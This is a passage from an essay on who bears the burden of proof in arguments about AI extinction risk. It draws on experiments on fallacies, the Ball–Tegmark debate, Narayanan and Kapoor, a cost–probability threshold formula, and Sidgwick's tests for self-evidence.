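A defender of the status quo may appeal to presumption and say he has nothing to prove. In *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), van Eemeren's team report how 70 Dutch pupils aged 17 and 18 judged such refusals. In every dialogue they judged, both speakers had taken a position, but one refused to defend his and told the other to go first or to supply all the proof.

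| What the refusing speaker was defending | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A position with no presumption in its favour (whether a politician was suitable for parliament) | 2.72 |
| A commonly accepted belief (that Dutch pupils find English easier than French) | 3.45 |
| The status quo (a speed limit of 120 rather than 150 km/h) | 3.48 |
| Sound replies, for comparison | 5.68 |

The pupils judged the refusal less harshly when the speaker had presumption on his side, but they still considered it unreasonable. For half of them, the speaker explained his refusal, for example by saying that the other person was the one proposing a new plan. This made no significant difference. The pupils did accept a refusal from people facing an accusation they could hardly disprove, such as a man whose partner said he had cheated on her, and rated those replies about as highly as the sound ones.

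If these attitudes carry over to AI, people who refuse to give reasons for a widely held view or an existing policy can expect a little more patience than others who refuse, but not approval.

### How far to trust the ratings

Most of the participants were Dutch students or pupils. The team repeated its personal-attack study in other countries, including Spain and Indonesia, but those results don't show how people there would rate an appeal to self-evidence. The researchers also wrote blatant examples and avoided emotionally charged subjects, whereas human extinction is highly charged.

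In *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?* (2010), Frank Zenker, a philosopher who admires the project, calls the dialogues nearly trivial and expects that people would do worse with more realistic ones. He also notes that participants judged a fallacy more leniently when they agreed with the view it supported. If so, a person who fears AI may overlook "obviously" in a warning but object to it in a dismissal, and a sceptic may do the reverse.

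Zenker also questions the statistics. The scale puts ratings in order, but nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, and averages make sense only if the steps are equal. Averages also hide how much individual participants disagreed. These problems are a good reason to ignore small differences, such as 3.45 versus 3.48, but a weaker objection to the gap between 3.04 and 4.68, which would disappear only if the steps were very uneven.

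Zenker's most basic question is what agreement among untrained people shows. Van Eemeren and his colleagues say that survey results can neither prove nor refute their rules, because what people accept doesn't settle what they ought to accept. Zenker concludes that the experiments are useful mainly for revealing what people can spot without training. That seems right, because the case for the obligation-to-defend rule is that two people can't settle a disagreement on its merits if one of them won't give reasons, and this would be true even if everyone disliked the rule. The ratings also show that ordinary listeners are likely to notice when a speaker breaks the rule openly.

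### Fallacies in disguise

Speakers may keep making these moves, despite how much people dislike them, partly because the moves are less blatant in real arguments. In *And then you are left holding the baby!* (2019), van Eemeren and Garssen tested a fallacy in which someone defends a factual claim by pointing to the good or bad consequences if it were true. In an open example, a woman says that the sun will probably never stop functioning, because otherwise life on Earth would become impossible. The 31 adults in the experiment gave such arguments an average rating of 2.10.

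In the disguised version, a woman says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because that view would give men an advantage in job applications. The phrase is ambiguous. Her reason is irrelevant if she means that men are not more rational, but relevant if she means that people should not describe men that way. Listeners tend to assume that a speaker is being reasonable, so they choose the second reading. The disguised arguments averaged 3.13, a full point higher, though participants still found them unreasonable.

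People can argue about AI in the same way. For example, someone might say, "We shouldn't see AI as an extinction risk, because that would scare people away from a useful technology." The reason bears on how people should talk about AI, but not on whether AI could kill everyone. A listener can expose the ambiguity by asking which of the two the speaker means.

In earlier experiments, the team found that people were also more tolerant of threats that sounded like advice, and of personal attacks that looked like replies to a false claim of expertise. None of these experiments tested disguised appeals to self-evidence. People who would object to "that speaks for itself" may well accept a phrase such as "as we all know" in the middle of a sentence, but that is a guess.

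### Whether "clearly" and "obviously" persuade

A person may rate a remark as unreasonable and still be persuaded by it, so the ratings don't show whether such wording persuades people. The nearest evidence comes from American courts. Lance Long, who teaches legal writing, and the statistician William Christensen studied intensifiers, words such as "very", "clearly" and "obviously", in the written arguments that lawyers submit to appeal courts. They published the study in 2008 and summarised it in *When Justices (Subconsciously) Attack* (2013).

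Lawyers who used many intensifiers, such as "clearly", usually lost more often, especially when they were bringing the appeal. But when the judges' own opinion was full of intensifiers, appellants who had also used many of them won more often. Long and Christensen therefore doubt that the words themselves cause lawyers to lose. They suspect that lawyers use them when they sense their case is weak.

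Judges seem to do something similar. Those who wrote dissents, knowing they had been outvoted, used more intensifiers than those who wrote for the majority. Majority opinions also contained more intensifiers when a case produced a dissent.

A writer who keeps saying "obviously" may only be expecting resistance, so the habit doesn't mean the writer is probably wrong. A dissenting judge has lost the vote but doesn't necessarily have the worse argument, and people on both sides of the AI debate can feel outnumbered.

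Other research is mixed on whether intensifiers help or harm a speaker. In two surveys, appellate judges said that intensifiers made a brief annoying, less persuasive and less credible. Of the other studies Long and Christensen review, some also found that intensifiers damage a writer's credibility, while others found no effect or a positive one. The lawyer Bryan Garner warns in his style manual that "clearly" and "obviously" may "reassure the writer but not the reader". This is good style advice, but nobody has shown that calling AI risk obvious, or obviously absurd, wins people over or puts them off.

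### When "obviously" is harmless

In the main self-evidence experiment, the stock phrase always came after someone had asked for a reason. The students were rating a refusal to answer, so their low scores don't apply to everyone who says "obviously" when first stating a view.

Speakers often use "obvious" or "obviously" for emphasis and then give their reasons. Assimakis Tseronis, who studies argument and language, suggests in *The Management Of The Burden Of Proof* (2006) that "clearly" tells listeners how strong the speaker thinks his evidence is, while "obviously" tells them something about where it comes from. His dissertation, *Qualifying Standpoints* (2009), gives the example of someone who couldn't see a theatre's stage door but wrote that "obviously" someone was there, because people were calling out "hello". Yudkowsky in TIME and Marcus in his reply to the doom forecasts also gave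 reasons, which readers can examine whether they are good or bad.

"Obviously" can also stand in for an argument the speaker has already given. A lecturer who has spent an hour on the failures of current safety tests may end with "so obviously we need better tests". If a latecomer asks why, the lecturer can repeat the main point or say where to find it.

Finally, "obviously" may introduce something that everyone in the conversation already accepts. Two engineers who both know that chatbots make mistakes don't need to prove it to each other before discussing how to reduce them. But if one of the engineers tells a public meeting that "obviously, we will have superintelligence in ten years", he may mislead the audience by treating a disputed forecast as common ground. Another of the ten rules forbids falsely presenting something as an accepted starting point.

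The simplest way to tell these cases from an evasion is to ask "Why?" A speaker using harmless shorthand can give a reason or point to one, while someone evading the question will probably repeat that the claim is obvious. A reader can't ask, but can check whether the author gives reasons in the next few paragraphs or in other work.

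## Deciding who owes an argument

Asking "Why?" only helps a reader if the other person has a duty to answer. People arguing about AI often try to settle who has that duty with a slogan, such as "the companies have to prove it's safe" or "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". These slogans blur the question of who has to give reasons in a discussion with the question of what a government should do while nobody can prove anything. The first question is fairly easy to answer, but the second is much harder, and most of the real disagreement is about it.

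### Doubters and claimants

As the first section explained, people have to defend their claims but not their doubts. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001) add in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* that a doubter can protect herself by saying at the outset that she takes no opposite view and only wants to hear the reasons. She can then ask questions as hard as she likes without having to prove anything. But she can't treat a poor answer as proof of the opposite. For example, if a campaigner fails to show that AI will probably kill everyone, it doesn't follow that it won't.

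| Remark | What the speaker owes |
|---|---|
| "I'm not convinced that AI could kill everyone." | Nothing |
| "AI will never kill everyone." | Reasons to think it won't |
| "Superintelligence would probably kill everyone." | Reasons to think it would |
| "Governments should ban large training runs." | Reasons to think the danger is real and that a ban would do more good than harm |
| "A ban would make things worse." | Reasons to think it would |

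People switch between these remarks, often without noticing. A sceptic may start with "I'm not convinced", end with "so it's nonsense", and still expect the other side to do all the arguing.

When both people have made claims, one of them has to defend theirs first. In a later paper, *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002) separate the duty to defend a claim from the duty to defend it first. In one of their dialogues, someone finds a purple vase broken and says "You dropped it!" The other person denies it, and the accuser replies "Make me believe you didn't." Both have made claims, but the accuser should go first, because the accusation upsets what the two had taken for granted about each other.

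In another dialogue, someone mentions that Jan's train to Warsaw leaves at ten, and the listener thinks it leaves at a different time. The listener should give his reasons first, because the speaker was passing on ordinary information and had no reason to expect a dispute. Once he has, the speaker has to defend ten o'clock, so presumption only postpones a person's duty to argue.

### Two exemptions

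A person may refuse to defend a claim if he has already defended it successfully against the same opponent, from the same starting points, and nothing has changed. A public figure can't use this exemption against a newcomer who never heard the original defence, although he can tell the newcomer where to find it.

New evidence also ends the exemption. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described one such case in Cognitive Revolution's late 2025 debate, *Superintelligence*. In the spring of 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms from AI. He doubted that training ever bigger models would produce one that could help someone make a bioweapon, but said that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, later that year, which gave anyone who had lost the argument to him in the spring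 good reason to reopen it. Ball went on to support a narrower bill, SB 53.

The other exemption applies when the two people can't agree on any starting point, including the rules of the discussion. For example, someone who treats all contrary evidence as part of a conspiracy leaves the other person nothing to argue from. This exemption is easy to abuse, because people are quick to decide that an opponent is beyond reason. Rudeness or a stubborn refusal to be persuaded isn't enough to justify it. Both exemptions excuse the speaker only from that particular discussion, so an onlooker who wants to know whether the claim is true still needs the reasons.

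### Must whoever wants change argue first?

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop and writer on rhetoric, held that change is not good in itself, so the person who demands it should give a reason for it. This is often sensible. If a town has managed for years without a bypass, it is fair to ask the people who want one what it would achieve.

The rule works less well for AI, because people can't agree what the existing state of affairs is. They may describe it differently, and both accurately. A company may say that it has always been free to build and release software, and that regulators want to change this. A campaigner may say that humans have always run the planet, and that the company wants to change that. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser raise the same difficulty about disputes in general. They quote a writer who thought that late twentieth-century debate had reversed Whately's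 rule, so that anyone defending an existing institution had to show it was doing its job.

Other considerations can also outweigh the rule. In *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988), the philosopher Douglas Walton treats a burden of proof as the weight of argument one side needs to persuade the other. He says four things affect it: the claims themselves, the rules of the discussion, each claim's initial plausibility, and special needs such as safety. For example, someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should handle it as if it were. A doctor in an emergency should likewise "err on the side of life" when the danger is unclear, provided the downsides are acceptable.

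That proviso is important. Checking a gun takes Larry a few seconds. Treating AI as a loaded gun may also take little effort if it means testing a model before release, but it requires a very large sacrifice if it means not building the model at all.

Walton also points out that doing nothing can be a choice with consequences. A government that passes no law on AI has still decided who may build it. Courts deal with this by setting a default for each issue. The prosecution has to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but a defendant who pleads insanity may have to prove the insanity. A customer who says a dry cleaner lost her dress, but who has lost her receipt, can't win compensation by arguing that the cleaner can't prove she never left the dress there.

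One possible reason for these defaults is that one side wants change. Another is that one side can get the evidence more easily. An AI company can run tests on an unreleased model that outsiders can't, so it makes sense to ask the company first what the model can do.

### "Developers must show safety first"

Ball's opponent in the 2025 debate was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute had just published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

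Tegmark wants AI companies to make a case for safety to independent experts, as drug companies do to the Food and Drug Administration. He says this would "shift the burden of proof" to the companies from politicians, who now have to explain why a system is dangerous. He thinks some technologies, including hydrogen bombs and superintelligence, are so powerful that one mistake is too many, though he accepts that people learned to manage fire and cars by making mistakes.

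Ball replies that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators, he says, ask a manufacturer for specific, checkable statements about a plane's parts, not for proof that it will never crash. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent statements would be for a general-purpose AI. He also expects a licensing body to consider more than extinction. It might block a useful model because the model threatened jobs, and established industries would encourage it to. In his view, anyone proposing such a regulatory system faces "a high burden of proof", which its supporters haven't met.

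Tegmark has a good answer to the point about proving negatives, because a safety standard can require a numerical risk estimate instead of a proof. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Tegmark says he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the American government.

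It is doubtful that anyone could meet even that requirement for a superintelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends such a strict standard, but concedes that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before it is trained. Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, are standard in nuclear power and aviation. But researchers quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) found "little clarity" about what one would look like for the most advanced AI.

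A standard that no company can meet is effectively a ban. Tegmark accepts this for superintelligence and says a wait of twenty years would be fine. But he then has to defend the policy as a ban, with all its drawbacks, and can't present it as the way we ordinarily treat risky products.

Some companies have already accepted part of this burden by treating uncertainty as a reason for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. But *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under such schemes the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own precautions are good enough. A duty to give reasons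 is worth much less if the developer also judges whether those reasons are adequate.

### "Show the danger before you restrict"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden of argument on the people who forecast the danger. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that figure without asking for the evidence behind it. They argue that a government needs especially good evidence to restrict what people may do, because a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

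They don't think forecasts of extinction from AI meet that standard. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar events to count and no reliable theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while people with strong records of forecasting other events gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

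This is a strong objection to any law that depends on a precise figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Aryeh Englander made this point in a reply to the essay, asking whether uncertainty doesn't cut both ways. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so they owe evidence for it. They concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful.

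Their more recent position is easier to defend. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that a measure needs a stronger case the more it has of three features: it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The essay adds that a restriction is harder to justify when a milder alternative is available. A worldwide ban enforced by emergency powers therefore needs a stronger case than a rule about publishing test results, as it should.

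They prefer resilience instead, by which they mean making society better able to withstand harm from any source. For example, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could help hospitals find security flaws in their computer systems. These measures are good ideas even if AI turns out to be fairly harmless, but they mainly defend against people who misuse AI. It is much less clear that they would stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control, which is what Tegmark fears.

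### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Critics of AI doom often use the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen similarly asked what testable hypothesis the people predicting doom had, and what would falsify it. Those questions are fair, because someone who forecasts the end of humanity and can't name anything that would change their mind has given others little reason to believe them.

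People disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Ball observes that technologies have always helped to improve themselves, as when people used iron tools to make better iron, and that this has never led to a runaway process. An AI that rapidly improved itself beyond human control would break the pattern. Tegmark replies that humans took part in every earlier case and set the pace. He thinks it would be remarkable if people kept control of machines that surpassed them at everything and no longer needed them.

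Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same division in a larger set of arguments. They used language models to break down arguments that prominent AI optimists and pessimists had made on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The two sides differed little in their moral values. On existential risk, they differed mainly over whether designers can anticipate how a complex system will behave, and speakers often left their assumptions about this unstated. Someone who thinks designers usually can will find doom extraordinary, while someone who thinks they usually can't will find lasting control extraordinary. Each can use the slogan against the other, so it doesn't tell us who should argue first. Asking both speakers what they assume about complex systems, and why, is more useful.

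Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, suspects that claims of existential risk face less scrutiny than claims about other risks. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he recalls that American cigarette companies met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He writes that technology companies still do this when their products are accused of present harm. As an example, he cites experts for Meta and YouTube who told a court that the evidence of addictive design was too weak. But AI executives don't ask for more research before warning that their products might end civilisation. He thinks the warnings help the executives by distracting politicians from discrimination and deepfakes.

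Kayser-Bril's complaint about double standards is fair. An executive who wants solid proof before regulators act on discrimination, but none before they act on extinction, should explain the difference. His account of the motive is more speculative, and it doesn't fit the academics who give the same warning with no product to sell. His tobacco story can also be used against him, because cigarette companies benefited from a rule that regulators must wait for more evidence, and people died during the wait. The best reply to him is that different standards of proof may be reasonable when the possible losses differ so much in size.

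### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Price thinks we should demand much better odds when the whole species is at stake. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable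 risk from AI.

Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He says he takes no side on how great the danger is. He objects that dismissing it required far more confidence than the editors' expertise could have justified, when leading scientists in the field were worried.

This is convincing as an argument for paying attention. With few resources, a journal can take a warning seriously or a government can hire people to look into it. Price's rules of thumb also answer the alien landing example, because he tells us to listen to people with relevant expertise, and few experts are warning of aliens.

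The argument doesn't show that the risk from AI is above the bar or support any particular policy. Price compares his low bar with the criminal courts, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden because of the harm of convicting the innocent. But the comparison can also help his opponents. Courts demand strong proof because the state is about to take away someone's freedom, and a mistaken ban on AI would have victims too, such as patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. We therefore need to weigh the harm from ignoring a real danger against the harm from acting on a false one.

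### A threshold instead of a slogan

A simple formula does this. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the government does not adopt a measure, and *L* the loss if the harm happens. The measure removes a share *r* of the risk and costs *C*, which includes any benefits that people give up because of it. On average the measure prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when that figure is greater than *C*. Rearranging gives:

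***p* > *C* / (*rL*)**

Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and two measures would each remove a fifth of the risk. The figures and labels are invented.

| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Calculation | The measure is worth it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 1 | 1 / (0.2 × 1,000) | 0.5% |
| A long halt to development | 50 | 50 / (0.2 × 1,000) | 25% |

A person who puts the risk at 3%, like the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, should support the tests and oppose the halt. Someone who puts it at 0.38%, like the median forecaster, should oppose both, although the case for the tests fails only narrowly. Every estimate in MacAskill's range of 1% to 40% justifies the tests, but the range doesn't settle whether the halt is justified.

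In their debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates AI, and Ball put the chance of doom at about 0.01%. According to the host of Cognitive Revolution, Ball later said he had made up the number on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Both measures are easily worth it at 90%, but at 0.01% a measure that removed a fifth of the risk would be worth at most 0.02 units, a fiftieth of the cost of the tests. Most people are between these two men, and they can often agree on a cheap measure without agreeing on a probability.

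Passing the threshold doesn't make a measure the best choice. Suppose the tests would remove 15% of the risk at a cost of 1, while a halt would remove 20% at a cost of 50. The halt would remove an extra 5% of the risk at an extra cost of 49, which would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 98%. People who propose drastic measures therefore have to show what those measures would add to milder ones.

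The formula also helps to decide who owes an argument. Someone who proposes a measure owes reasons for thinking that the danger is likely enough, that the measure would reduce it, and that the measure's drawbacks are tolerable. Evidence of danger supports only the first of these claims. An opponent who only doubts one of the estimates owes no further argument, but one who says the measure would backfire has to defend that claim.

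### Very small chances of enormous losses

The formula can go badly wrong when *L* is enormous. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, which could make the loss a billion units instead of 1,000. The formula would then justify a halt if the chance of catastrophe were above one in four million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

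Nobody can reliably estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring method, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better. So we can't use a good track record to judge whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

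A halt might also lead to enormous losses, for example by delaying a technology that would have saved humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid. If a one in four million chance of disaster justifies a halt, a similar chance that the halt leads to disaster may rule it out. It seems wiser not to base an expensive policy on a probability that nobody can distinguish from zero. This objection doesn't settle the question of AI risk, because many informed people put the risk at several per cent, but they owe reasons for those figures.

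### Not knowing whether a measure would work

Most public argument is about *p*, the probability of catastrophe, although *r*, the share of that risk a halt would remove, is often just as uncertain. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, a halt that costs 50 and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%. If it removes a tenth of the risk, *p* must be above 50%. If it removes only a twentieth, it would do no more than break even, even if catastrophe were certain.

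Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate, thought that Ball and Tegmark would propose similar policies if both moved to a probability of about 25%, but they might not. Ball doubts that countries would cooperate on a ban, whereas Tegmark thinks the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Ball that restrictions are hard to enforce. Makers of nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain, but the basic techniques of AI are widely known, so rivals are only months behind the leading companies. If that is right, restrictions on the leaders may gain little time, and evidence that superintelligence would be deadly doesn't show otherwise.

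Defining *p* is also a problem. One reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that an asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, so we can estimate the risk before anyone acts. AI companies, by contrast, work on making their systems controllable simply because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no natural "do nothing" baseline. Two people may quote very different probabilities because one assumes this work will continue and improve and the other doesn't. They should agree on that assumption before comparing numbers.

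### Measures that add risk

A measure may also create its own danger. Ball worries that under a ban only a specially approved group could study superintelligence, and that this group might become a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic steps to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

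We can include this by adding the expected harm to the cost. Suppose the compulsory tests, which cost 1, also created a 1% chance of a disaster half as bad as the original one. That would add 5 to the cost (1% of 500) and raise the threshold from 0.5% to 3%. A side effect that sounds minor can thus matter more than the direct cost. If a measure increased the risk it was supposed to reduce, no value of *p* could justify it on safety grounds.

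Opponents of regulation also owe an argument when they predict a harmful side effect. "A ban would lead to tyranny" is a forecast about an unprecedented situation, like "superintelligence would kill everyone", and needs the same kind of support. The speaker should explain how the tyranny would come about, roughly how likely it is, and why a better-designed measure couldn't avoid it.

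## Testing whether a claim is self-evident

A speaker who is asked for reasons may answer that the claim needs none, because anyone who understands it can see that it is true. Sometimes this is right, since nobody has to argue that a triangle has three sides. Philosophers have worked out conditions a claim should meet before anyone calls it self-evident. Psychologists have found that doubtful or false claims can feel just as plainly true to people.

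### Self-evident and obvious

The standard definition of self-evidence comes from the philosopher Robert Audi, who holds that a claim is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. He adds that anyone who believes the claim on that basis knows it to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intuitionism in Ethics*, 2014).

A claim can be obvious or self-evident without being both. One of the encyclopedia's examples of a self-evident claim that isn't obvious is that a man can be both the father and the grandfather of the same child. Many people doubt this until they think of incest, and then they see that it is true without having to find a real case.

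Audi (2018), in *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, argues that people can rationally dispute even a self-evident claim, because they can know what a sentence means without having the kind of understanding that justifies believing it. In logic or mathematics, then, it could be fair to reply that doubters haven't understood a claim deeply enough. Someone convinced of AI doom can't rely on that reply, because thinking about the meaning of "superintelligent AI would kill everyone" won't tell us what goals an AI picks up in training, or whether engineers can change them. We need evidence for that, and we need it just as much for "AI will never kill everyone".

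Neither the forecast of extinction nor its denial is self-evident in Audi's sense. People who call one of them obvious usually mean, more loosely, that any informed person who looked at the evidence would agree. Readers can test that claim too, using a much older set of conditions.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out four conditions that a seemingly self-evident claim must meet to be as certain as any claim can be. He was writing about morality, but he thought the premises of any inquiry should come close to meeting them.

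1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other claims we accept as self-evident.
4. Other competent judges don't reject it.

The first condition is harder to meet than it seems. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether that includes a promise to someone who has since died, or one that a liar tricked you into making. Sidgwick found that throughout common-sense morality, people agree on a vague maxim and start to differ once somebody makes it exact. The claim "AI is dangerous" also gets wide agreement because it is vague.

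Sidgwick also warned against "sham-axioms", which seem certain only because they are disguised tautologies. "An AI that nobody could control would be out of control" and "a machine that only follows orders won't rebel" are both undeniable, but we can't learn from them whether anyone will build either kind of machine.

These conditions are demanding, and the encyclopedia notes that Sidgwick's own moral principles fail them. If a claim fails any of them, we should be less confident that it is self-evident, but it may still be true.

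### When to dismiss a dissenter at once

Sidgwick's fourth condition applies to conclusions reached by reasoning as well as to first principles. He says that if another person contradicts me, and I have no more reason to suspect that he is mistaken than that I am, comparing our judgments leaves me neutral, at least for a time.

The philosopher David Christensen gave the example of a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. She should now be much less sure of her answer and check it with a calculator.

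Suppose instead that her friend says the share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. She can reject this without redoing the sum, even though his record at arithmetic is as good as hers, because a fifth of the bill can't be larger than the bill. He has probably misplaced a decimal point, or he is joking.

This is the best case for dismissing a disagreement, and it depends on a check that both friends accept and can carry out in seconds. A few claims about AI fail such a check. For example, a sceptic might still insist that no AI could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. We can dismiss this claim quickly because an AI reached that standard in July 2025, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

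The forecast that AI will cause extinction can't be checked this way. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain and LeCun thinks it is hardly worth worrying about, so at least one of them is badly wrong. But both are making guesses about the future, and no fact they agree on rules out either one.

### Why a doubtful claim can feel obvious

Sidgwick thought that people often mistake other things for self-evidence, including opinions they have heard many times and their own strong feelings. Later experiments support this view and point to other causes of the mistake.

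People who know an answer find it hard to remember what it was like not to know. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Many other researchers have found the same effect, known as hindsight bias. Someone who has worried about AI for twenty years may likewise have forgotten why the argument once needed explaining. A sceptic who remembers old predictions of disaster may feel that anyone could have seen they would fail.

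Another cause is that arguments about AI are long and speakers skip steps. In the podcast interviews that Truong and colleagues analysed, a typical argument had about five premises, and speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions. They also left out about a third of their causal claims. A listener who loses track of the steps may judge the argument by whether the conclusion sounds right.

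In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed how strong the temptation is to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They asked people whether conclusions followed logically from short arguments such as this one: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. These arguments had two premises each, so an argument with five gives a listener more chances to stop checking.

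Repetition also makes claims seem truer. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. The increase occurred for both true and false statements, while ratings of the new statements barely changed. Other laboratories have repeated this result many times. The rise is small, but the students saw each repeated statement only three times, and someone who reads about AI doom, or jokes about doomers, every evening may see the same sentence hundreds of times. A person who finds a claim about AI risk obvious can check whether they have learned a new reason for it or only heard the same conclusion again.

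Moral conviction is harder to test. The philosopher Joshua Knobe published the closest well-replicated experiment in 2003. He told people in a New York park about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan after hearing that it will also harm the environment, which he says he doesn't care about at all. Of these people, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story except that the plan would *help* the environment, and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally. A large international project repeated the experiment in 2018 with similar results. The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories, so people's moral view of what happened seems to have affected their answer to what looks like a factual question.

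Something similar may happen with AI. A person who is angry that companies are gambling with everybody's life may think the gamble will obviously end badly. But a gamble can be wrong even if it isn't likely to end badly. Pointing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a stranger and pulling the trigger is obviously terrible, even though the stranger will probably live.

### Why a true claim can feel absurd

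People also reject good arguments because the conclusion sounds wrong. Evans and his colleagues included valid arguments too. One was that if no nutritional things are inexpensive, and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, then some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. People accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones.

A claim can also seem absurd because nobody can yet say how it would work. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he couldn't convincingly explain what pushed them. Marcus's demand that somebody explain how a machine could kill every human is fair. The geologists' demand for an explanation was fair too, but Wegener was right that the continents move even though he couldn't meet it.

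People have often underestimated AI. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, admits that before ChatGPT appeared, he and most other AI researchers thought such abilities were decades away. Williams reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") gave an AI only a 2.3% chance of winning the mathematics gold medal by 2025. That forecast missed, but unlikely things do happen, so one miss doesn't show that the forecasters were careless. Still, the same group put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and a low number from them is less reassuring about AI than it would be about elections.

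People sometimes reject every version of a claim because they find one version absurd. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen thinks many people dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they can't believe in a superintelligence that escapes and turns on humanity. He thinks the more basic danger is the power that such systems would confer, because they would make it easier to create dangerous technologies. Someone who rejects the rogue AI scenario therefore still has to consider the risk that a person could use AI to design a virus.

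If a claim sounds crazy, that is still some evidence against it, as Williams acknowledges, because crazy things rarely happen. This justifies asking for better evidence than usual, but anyone who wants to call the claim false has to look at the evidence people offer in response.

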